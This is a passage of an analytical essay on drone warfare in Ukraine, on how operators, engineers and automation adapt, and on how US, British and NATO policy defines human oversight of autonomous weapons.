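Terminal guidance works during a flight, but people built it between flights, and much of the war's best-known ingenuity also took place then. The American company Skydio sent Ukraine its X2 drone, which used fixed radio frequencies because it was built to army requirements from wars where jamming was rare. Russian jammers defeated it in 2022, and pilots could not retune it in the air. Over the next two years, Skydio's staff made more than 30 visits to Ukraine and developed a successor that resists jamming and navigates without satellites. KSE Institute (2025) lists similar changes by Ukrainian firms, including satellite links, navigation by camera and modems that use several frequency bands.

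Fibre-optic cable is another way to counter jamming. The drone unwinds a thin cable behind it, which carries the pilot's commands in place of radio. Jammers can't affect the signal, and hills interfere with it less, as The War Zone notes in an interview with a drone commander from the Azov brigade. Unlike terminal guidance, which removes the need for a pilot in the final seconds, cable strengthens the argument for operators because it keeps the pilot in control until impact. In the earlier test, cable raises *a*, so the operator's ability to improvise becomes useful again in places where jamming had made it worthless.

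A new drone design can require flying skill as well as replace it. A control cable can snag on a tree, or tangle if the pilot circles or doubles back. Jajcay heard that cable-controlled drones are even harder to fly than radio-controlled ones, and several pilots he spoke to resisted using them. According to the Institute for the Study of War, a Ukrainian brigade in the Kharkiv area observed that Russian forces still mostly used radio because they lacked trained operators.

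Fibre-optic control also depends on what factories can supply. Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) quotes a soldier whose unit had to take risks hauling faulty fibre-optic drones back from the front to exchange them for working ones. Jajcay wrote in 2025 that a drone with 10 kilometres of cable cost about twice as much as a similar radio-controlled one, and that Ukraine was chronically short of the cabled drones. If cable stays scarce, armies have a strong incentive to choose onboard guidance, which needs less from the pilot.

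Some of the most important changes involved no new equipment. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia’s Drone Line Experiment* (2026) describes how a Russian army reorganised its attack drones in the summer of 2025. Previously each regiment or brigade had covered its own area. The new scheme divided 32 kilometres of front into 18 sectors in two bands. One group of crews attacked troops up to 5 kilometres beyond the Ukrainian front line, and another attacked supply routes 5 to 10 kilometres beyond it. Russian commanders extended the scheme to a much larger force, which had about 1,700 drone crews by autumn. They kept statistics on which drones worked and redrew the sectors several times. The changes narrowed Ukraine's lead but did not produce a breakthrough.

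Each side also adapts to the other's adaptations. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), describes Russian forces hunting Ukrainian pilots to push them back from the front, which shortens the pilots' reach. Russia has also copied Ukrainian drone tactics, which reduces the advantage Ukraine gains from them. A good redesign therefore loses value over time, and someone has to keep producing new ones.

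Long-range attacks rely even more on work done beforehand. The Lyutyi, a Ukrainian drone reportedly responsible for up to 80 per cent of successful strikes on Russian oil refineries, can fly parts of its route by itself. Routes for such drones often have more than 1,000 waypoints, chosen to avoid air defences. One operator told CSIS that he receives a 15-to-20-page plan that sets out the mission minute by minute. The final approach is still mainly manual, and may have to go around pipes and into the wind. Even with such planning, only about 10 per cent of drones reach well-defended sites, according to a RUSI study described in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. Ukrainian planners have responded by getting better at finding sites without air defences.

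Russian long-range drones also improved quickly. Petriv reports in *Russia's Drone Strikes Triple in Effectiveness, Ukrainian Officials Warn* that, according to Ukrainian Air Force officials, about 15 per cent reached their targets from April to June 2025, up from 5 per cent in the previous quarter. The figures don't separate the causes, but new designs, routes and tactics could explain a threefold rise in a few months much more easily than better decisions in the air could.

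### Which kind of adaptation has mattered more

By a rough estimate from Jajcay's tally, engineers, suppliers and commanders had far more room to improve the results than his team's pilots did. Perfect flying and no dead batteries would have saved at most the 10 sorties in the table's last row, which would have added about 8 successful strikes per 100 sorties after the usual share of duds. A link immune to jamming and stray signals would have added about 25, if the rescued sorties had then gone as well as the others. Reliable fuses would have added 10.

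This comparison understates the pilots' contribution because, like the accident records, it gives causes only for the losses. Some of the 43 successes may have depended on a pilot's improvisation, such as diving from a height after the signal faded, but the tally doesn't show how many. Without pilots, the drones might have had far fewer successes.

Overall, the evidence from the front still favours changes made between flights. Arms Control Wonk's *ON ‘FIRMS’ Ground* used satellite detections of fires to measure how far from the front line the fighting reached each week, and found that long-range strikes became more common in 2025. New equipment, such as fibre-optic drones, probably explains part of the increase, although other long-range weapons also start fires. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, the ability to design, build, field and adapt uncrewed systems rapidly is a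 core determinant of battlefield effectiveness.

This is strong evidence of human adaptability, but it supports a different conclusion from Taylor's, which was about adjustments during a mission. An engineer who rewrites tracking software because the previous day's drones chased decoys doesn't need to be connected to any drone in flight. This evidence therefore supports keeping people in the unit and the workshop more clearly than it supports keeping them in control of drones in flight.

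Workshops learn from pilots, so separating the two completely would be a mistake. One guidance company told CSIS that it continuously collects reports of problems from new pilots and changes its product in response. A pilot who watches a drone fail can say that the picture froze just after the drone passed a particular tree line. Flight logs could supply some of that information without a pilot, but only if engineers had thought to record it.

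### One pilot, several vehicles

Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, and in most units each drone in the air needs its own pilot. Ukrainian developers have made reducing that burden a major aim. Lasar's Group, a drone unit of the Ukrainian National Guard, flies heavy bomber drones that return to base. Its pilots sit in bunkers in the rear while ground crews launch the aircraft, which carry Starlink satellite terminals (DroneXL, 2026). The unit says it had destroyed $14 billion worth of equipment by April 2026 (LB.ua, 2026).

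A bomber's target may be 35 to 60 kilometres from the launch site, more than 25 minutes' flight each way. The pilot used to stay with the bomber for the whole trip. Lasar's Group now uses route-planning software to fly the bombers there and back, and one pilot handles up to five, connecting to each for a few minutes to line up the strike.

This works because each bomber needs the pilot for only a small part of its mission. If a bomber flies out for 25 minutes, needs the pilot for 4, and flies home for 25, it occupies the pilot for 7 per cent of the mission. Five bombers would occupy the pilot for 37 per cent, well below the 70 per cent at which performance tended to suffer in laboratory studies. But the planner has to stagger the arrivals. If all five reached their targets together, the last would have to wait 16 minutes over enemy territory.

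This gives the operator fewer chances to adapt. The pilot can call off a strike or choose a better aim point, but may not be watching when one of the other bombers meets a new air defence position on the way. The unit evidently values an extra bomber more than having a pilot watch each flight over empty fields. Public accounts don't compare losses before and after the change, so they don't show how many bombers are lost because the pilot wasn't watching. American experiments had already shown that one commander could direct a far larger swarm, but not under enemy fire.

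Other jobs are also becoming more automated. Sine Engineering, a Ukrainian company, sells modules that let a small reconnaissance drone fly to an observation point, work there for 30 to 40 minutes and return, while the pilot only turns the camera. Its chief executive, Andrii Chulyk, says that reconnaissance accounts for 70 to 80 per cent of the current need for autonomy. Ukrainian official Davyd Aloian told Defense One that about ten people might one day approve interceptions for a whole network of drones, which would then fly to their targets automatically. Those people would have a much smaller job than operators who guide an interceptor to its target.

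Ground robots are less autonomous than aerial drones because the ground is harder to predict than the sky. DevDroid, which makes armed robots, lets them cross only short stretches without a link before the operator takes over again. Front-line roads have craters and no lane markings, and DevDroid representative Oleh Fedoryshyn pointed out that even Tesla needed ten years to make its autopilot work on ordinary roads. Yevhen Lesin of the Nemesis drone brigade warned against adding autonomy for its own sake. For example, launching drones automatically from ground robots causes technical problems that take more people to solve.

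### Tired pilots and short courses

Ukrainian commanders cite fatigue and fear among their reasons for wanting more automation. FPV pilots control pitch, roll, yaw and throttle by hand while an enemy may be trying to find and kill them. CSIS lists stress, bad weather and the threat of counterattack as causes of mistakes, and Jajcay says that even experienced pilots routinely hit trees and power lines. These accounts don't measure how much a pilot's accuracy falls over a shift or a month at the front, so nobody can say how many of the failures blamed on pilots come from exhaustion.

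Ukrainian drone pilots work very differently from Predator crews, who keep long, quiet watches. An FPV pilot is overloaded for 15 minutes, then may wait for a frequency or better weather. Remote control from the rear should reduce the danger to pilots, and automating the transit should reduce how much they fly. But a Lasar's Group pilot with five bombers may have to move straight from one target to the next all night. That replaces one kind of strain with another, whose effect on judgement is unknown.

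Automation also shortens training. The basic Ukrainian course for FPV pilots takes about five weeks, and Jajcay thought its graduates still needed experience to become proficient. Soldiers can learn to use terminal guidance in half an hour to a day, according to CSIS. This is a great advantage for an army that is short of people, but a soldier with one day's training may be unable to fly the drone by hand if the target lock fails. Bainbridge raised the same concern about operators who practise only with the automation. Drone schools have so far responded by teaching both manual flying and terminal guidance.

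### Where people still make the difference

Burke concludes from the August 2026 trip that people and older weapons such as tanks are still central to combat. One Ukrainian source told him that drones cause 97.8 per cent of Russian battlefield casualties, yet analysts and senior officers on the eastern front described drones as supporting the ground troops and armoured vehicles. An officer told the group that "artillery works all the time", whatever the weather. The interviewee in RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* likewise credits Ukraine's recent improvement more to better coordination of drones, infantry and artillery than to better use of drones alone.

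These are good reasons to doubt that drones can win a war without soldiers. They are weaker reasons to keep drone operators, because an army could need infantry to hold a village and still let its drones fly themselves. Coordination is more relevant to the case for operators. Somebody has to notice that the infantry has stopped, move the drones to cover it and ask the artillery to fire, which is adaptation to a changing mission in Taylor's sense. But a commander can do this without piloting any of the aircraft.

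The operator's clearest remaining job in Ukraine is choosing what to attack. Software can find vehicles that camouflage hides from the human eye, but engineers have to retrain it on fresh examples as the enemy invents new decoys. Until they do, a person who knows that no tank would park in the middle of a particular field may be the only protection against wasting the drone on a decoy. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people still steered every machine remotely.

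Bondar told an interviewer in March 2025 that "killer robots" were not yet on the battlefield (Nover, *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*). CSIS found that operators could override the automation and that people still decided whether to attack. This was partly because AI could not reliably find, select and strike targets by itself. The Ukrainian military wants to extend autonomy wherever it helps, and expects the human role to shrink towards approving attacks.

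## What military doctrine asks of the operator, and why

American, British and NATO policies keep a person involved mainly so that somebody is accountable for the use of force. They assign much of the responsibility for coping with surprises to the people who design and test the vehicle. The argument from adaptability appears more clearly in advisory studies, which are not binding.

### Two advisory studies

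In 2012 a Defense Science Board task force reviewed the Pentagon's many scales of autonomy, which resemble Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, found the scales unhelpful to designers because they focus on the computer instead of how it and its operator work together. The scales also imply that a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission, but the vehicle in the invented bridge flight changed levels.

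The task force wanted designers to work out who makes each decision, from the operator up to the commander, and how this changes between phases of a mission. It also wanted them to make trade-offs deliberately, such as that between optimal and resilient performance. Software tuned closely to well-understood conditions performs better in those conditions but is more brittle outside them.

In an invented example, one route planner succeeds on 99 per cent of ordinary missions but only 10 per cent of missions with a surprise. A more cautious planner, which keeps larger reserves, succeeds on 96 per cent and 60 per cent respectively. The first planner is better overall if surprises occur on fewer than about 5.7 per cent of missions. If an operator rescues 45 per cent of the surprise missions that either planner would have lost, as in the earlier example with the good link, that threshold rises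 to about 9.8 per cent. A capable operator therefore makes brittle software more acceptable, but a force that buys such software loses more if the operator is inattentive or the link fails.

The task force held that people supervise every autonomous system at some level. Like HFM-078's similar remark, this is vague and gives little guidance on what a person should do during a flight.

*Autonomous Horizons* (2015), from the office of Mica Endsley, then the US Air Force's chief scientist, offers more on that point. It envisages airmen and software working as a team, with control passing back and forth during the mission. Airmen would step in when the software met a situation it could not handle, which is essentially Taylor's argument. Endsley's office also drew on experiments, as few official texts do, but that research is mostly about how supervisors lose awareness or misjudge the automation.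 It supports improving displays and keeping operators busy, but is a poor guide to how often an airman who steps in will succeed.

### Human judgement over the use of force

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not cover unarmed platforms, so it would allow an unarmed aircraft photographing a bridge to fly with no operator.

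In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published during that period, described the update as pending. The rules discussed here date from January 2023, and the update could change them.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that human judgement means involvement in deciding "how, when, where, and why" to use a weapon. This need not include control during the mission. In a separate note, the Congressional Research Service (2026) says that a person must assess the environment and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously.

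Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to attack the trucks after checking that the road carries only military traffic. Ten minutes later, a bus joins the column. The commander exercised judgement over the launch, and the general rule does not require anyone to be watching when the bus appears. If the drone selects its own targets, officials must check beforehand that its design and planned use account for risks to non-targets, so detecting the bus may be left to the software.

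The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has chosen. Most of the terminal guidance in Ukraine would fit this description. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets, though a person can stop the operator-supervised kind. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. Supervised weapons are exempt if they target equipment, not people, and defend bases or crewed vehicles against very fast or massed attacks, when waiting for a person could be fatal.

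The directive requires that the operator of a supervised weapon be able to "intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable. Calling off an attack because a bus has appeared is a valuable adaptation. But Taylor was also thinking of operators who adapt to keep a mission going, like the one who found a way to photograph the bridge supports. The directive does not give that kind of adaptation as a reason for having an operator, and it uses the word "adaptive" only for adversaries.

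### Surprises as a design problem

Engineers and testers bear most of the responsibility for surprises. Under the directive, they must show that a weapon works as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". They must also analyse unanticipated emergent behaviour, which arises from the system without anyone having planned it. For example, two drones might keep swapping targets and never attack either one.

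The Department of Defense directive defines failure broadly. Possible causes include human error, jamming, decoys, "communications degradation" and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". Designers have to reduce both the probability of failure and its consequences, but the directive doesn't specify a particular test for unanticipated situations or a numerical pass mark. The aim is to make unintended attacks acceptably rare while still achieving the mission, so a weapon that never fires would not meet the requirement.

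The White House's memorandum goes further towards making adaptability a property of the machine. It calls for robust AI systems and defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", which is close to the opposite of brittleness. The White House now expects software to provide the tolerance of environmental variability that Taylor credited to the operator. The memorandum also requires controllability, the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which still leaves room for a person to intervene.

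The 2012 version of the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* explicitly barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from responding to a lost link by selecting and attacking targets that an authorised operator had not already chosen. The 2023 version has no separate rule for lost links, but its definitions have a similar effect, because a weapon designed to pick new targets after losing its link would count as autonomous and would normally need the senior approvals.

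The 2023 version also requires weapons to complete an attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input", and if it has no link to the operator, it can only terminate.

Suppose an armed semi-autonomous aircraft loses its link behind the ridge after its operator has selected the lead truck and allowed ten minutes for the attack. It may still attack that truck within the ten minutes, but it may not switch to a fuel lorry outside the column, even if the lorry is a more useful target. When the time runs out, it has to abandon the attack. The directive doesn't specify whether it should then climb, circle or fly home, because it regulates force, not navigation. Designers and planners have to choose a fallback that works with that day's wind and the remaining battery. These rules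 make the vehicle's behaviour more predictable, but they don't make the vehicle good at saving the mission.

The directive also provides for adaptation between missions, which was so important in Ukraine. Before the military fields an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, testers must have shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. There must also be a way to detect changes in the environment or in the data the weapon receives. But if the algorithms, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially, the weapon may need a new approval before development and another before fielding. A unit that meets a new kind of decoy every week could hardly wait for both. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these approvals for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit such waivers, and Congress now requires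 notification of each one.

The Congressional Research Service explains that a system would need new testing if its operating state changed, for example through machine learning. A controller like Neural-Fly, which changes only a few weights, might avoid repeated tests, but a weapon that rewrote its own tactics in combat would be much harder to approve.

### The reasons in the official wording

British policy also leaves the amount of human involvement open. JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence publication from November 2024, requires "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. The ministry's broader policy, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, calls for meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". A commander could reasonably take "context" to include the likelihood of surprises, and so give operators more to do over a contested town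 than over open sea. But the phrase would also suit a commander who cared only about legal responsibility.

NATO's principles for the use of AI, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, call for appropriate judgement and care, and add that "clear human responsibility shall apply". NATO's researchers continued to study performance separately. The NATO Science and Technology Organization's *Robots Underpinning Future NATO Operations* (2018) reuses the title of the HFM-078 report as a heading in its discussions of control, sensors and systems. It describes robotic technology as ready for defence, especially if a person drives the robot remotely. NATO's research therefore treats the operator as a remedy for the limits on using robots, but the 2018 report also lists human constraints among those limits, along with environmental and communications constraints.

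In June 2026, a US Senate committee approved a draft defence bill that would write more of the operator's role into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that autonomous weapons would have to allow supervision, give controllers adequate monitoring data, and include ways to intervene or stop an attack. They would also need fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. The stated purpose is to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

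Manual control is a useful fail-safe only if somebody is ready to use it. The committee's text largely follows a bill from Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The version published by the Office of Senator Coons (2026) would require personnel to "consistently monitor" deployed autonomous weapons that use AI. Lawmakers can make someone responsible for watching a screen, but the experiments on boredom suggest that this will not keep the person attentive.

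The table sorts these texts by the main reason their wording suggests.

| Text | What it asks for | Main reason | Use of human adaptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Science Board, 2012 | Computer and operator designed to work together | Performance | Part of the case for resilience |
| *Autonomous Horizons*, 2015 | Airmen and software that share control flexibly | Performance and trust | Explicit, with research mostly on supervisors' weaknesses |
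| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Responsibility, law and preventing unintended attacks | Not given as a reason |
| British policy | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | Control and oversight | Possible reading of "context" |
| NATO principles | "Clear human responsibility" | Responsibility | Not given as a reason |
| Senate committee draft, 2026 | Supervision and a manual fail-safe | Responsibility | Assumed in the manual fail-safe |

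Policies that keep people involved for the sake of responsibility are weak evidence that operators adapt well. Practical doubts about the machines also play some part. Just Security attributes many of the restrictions on autonomous weapons to remaining technical limitations, including unanticipated interactions with the environment. Such doubts support having a person who can stop the weapon, but they don't show whether that person could also rescue the mission.

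### Wingmen, small drones and a new command

Current American programmes differ in how much work they give people during a mission. The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets built to fly alongside fighters. Anduril's prototype, the YFQ-44A, first flew in October 2025 with nobody steering it by stick and throttle. It followed a mission plan, managed its own flight controls and engine, and returned to land at the push of a button, while an operator supervised on the loop. In combat, a fighter pilot could direct such aircraft, and the Air Force has said that a person will decide whether to use lethal force.

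The pilot would mostly work in the outermost control loop, assigning tasks and changing them when the enemy does something unexpected. A pilot nearby can also see the weather and may have a shorter radio link than a Predator crew on another continent. This would restore some of what an operator loses by moving from the cockpit to a console. But the pilot must also fly a fighter. If an enemy attacks the whole formation, the wingmen will need new orders when the pilot has the least time to give them.

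Operators of some smaller drones do more than the technology requires. Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, since they can find and track targets and coordinate with each other. But the operator still decides whether to attack each target, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive cited by Just Security. Earlier versions of another American drone, the Switchblade 600, could pursue a chosen target without a link to the operator, but people flew them for most of the mission and gave up control only for the final dive. Before the dive, the Switchblade's operator had many more chances to improvise than the operator of an Altius, whose main job is to approve or refuse attacks.

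A group of vehicles is harder to approve as a target when the group can change after the approval. Just Security gives the example of a swarm sent to attack a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may hunt them one by one as members of the original group. An operator with a working link could look at the new positions and decide. Without a link, the drones would have to apply a definition written before launch, and a broad definition could let them attack tanks that no operator had seen.

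The planned Autonomous Warfare Command is less directly concerned with individual missions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it in September 2026 as a single four-star headquarters for the services' scattered drone efforts. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* that one aim is to fix an acquisition system that can't keep up with technological change. The command should begin operating by October 2027, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

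Under the memo, the command's mission is to build and sustain affordable unmanned systems quickly in order to "operationalize adaptation". Adaptation here seems to mean what Ukrainian workshops do between flights, on the scale of a whole military. The mission statement does not mention operators. The memo also sets a deadline for instructing the services on robotics career fields, so the Pentagon evidently expects to need specialists. It could train them to fly drones, supervise swarms, repair robots or rewrite software, and only some of those jobs would involve Taylor's kind of adaptation.

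Practice may also differ from policy, and a design requirement for robustness helps only if the programme office enforces it. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, describes a congressional watchdog's finding that Pentagon AI projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines. The watchdog surveyed projects on target recognition and on seeing through camouflage, two tasks in which an enemy has good reason to create unfamiliar scenes.

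### Claims without counts

Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, an analyst outside government, makes one of the clearest recent statements of the adaptability argument. In a talk reported in Seapower's *Analyst*, he calls for more vehicles in the "messy middle" between full autonomy and remote control. He argues that varying the amount of human involvement gives commanders more options and makes up for some of automation's shortfalls. For example, the Navy's Triton surveillance drone can patrol by itself, but would need people to operate its sensors and redirect it if commanders used it to find targets for missiles.

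The Triton example fits Taylor's point about changed missions well, although it shows that the Navy would need people for a new task, not how well they would do it. Clark's other example is less relevant because it supports having a crew on the boat more than an operator at a distant console. The Navy had hoped that some unmanned boats would operate for months, but found that they needed maintenance and fuel after about a week, and that some might need people aboard all the time. A mechanic repairing a boat's engine is adapting to its faults, but has to be on the boat to do it. Clark also puts 90 per cent of the Pentagon's missions in the messy middle, but gives no count to support this.

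The Senate committee's draft could eventually produce better evidence by creating a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If the Pentagon also recorded what the operator did each time, analysts could begin to compare operators' rescues with their errors. The draft makes the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that weapons work against adaptive adversaries, but the 2027 budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.
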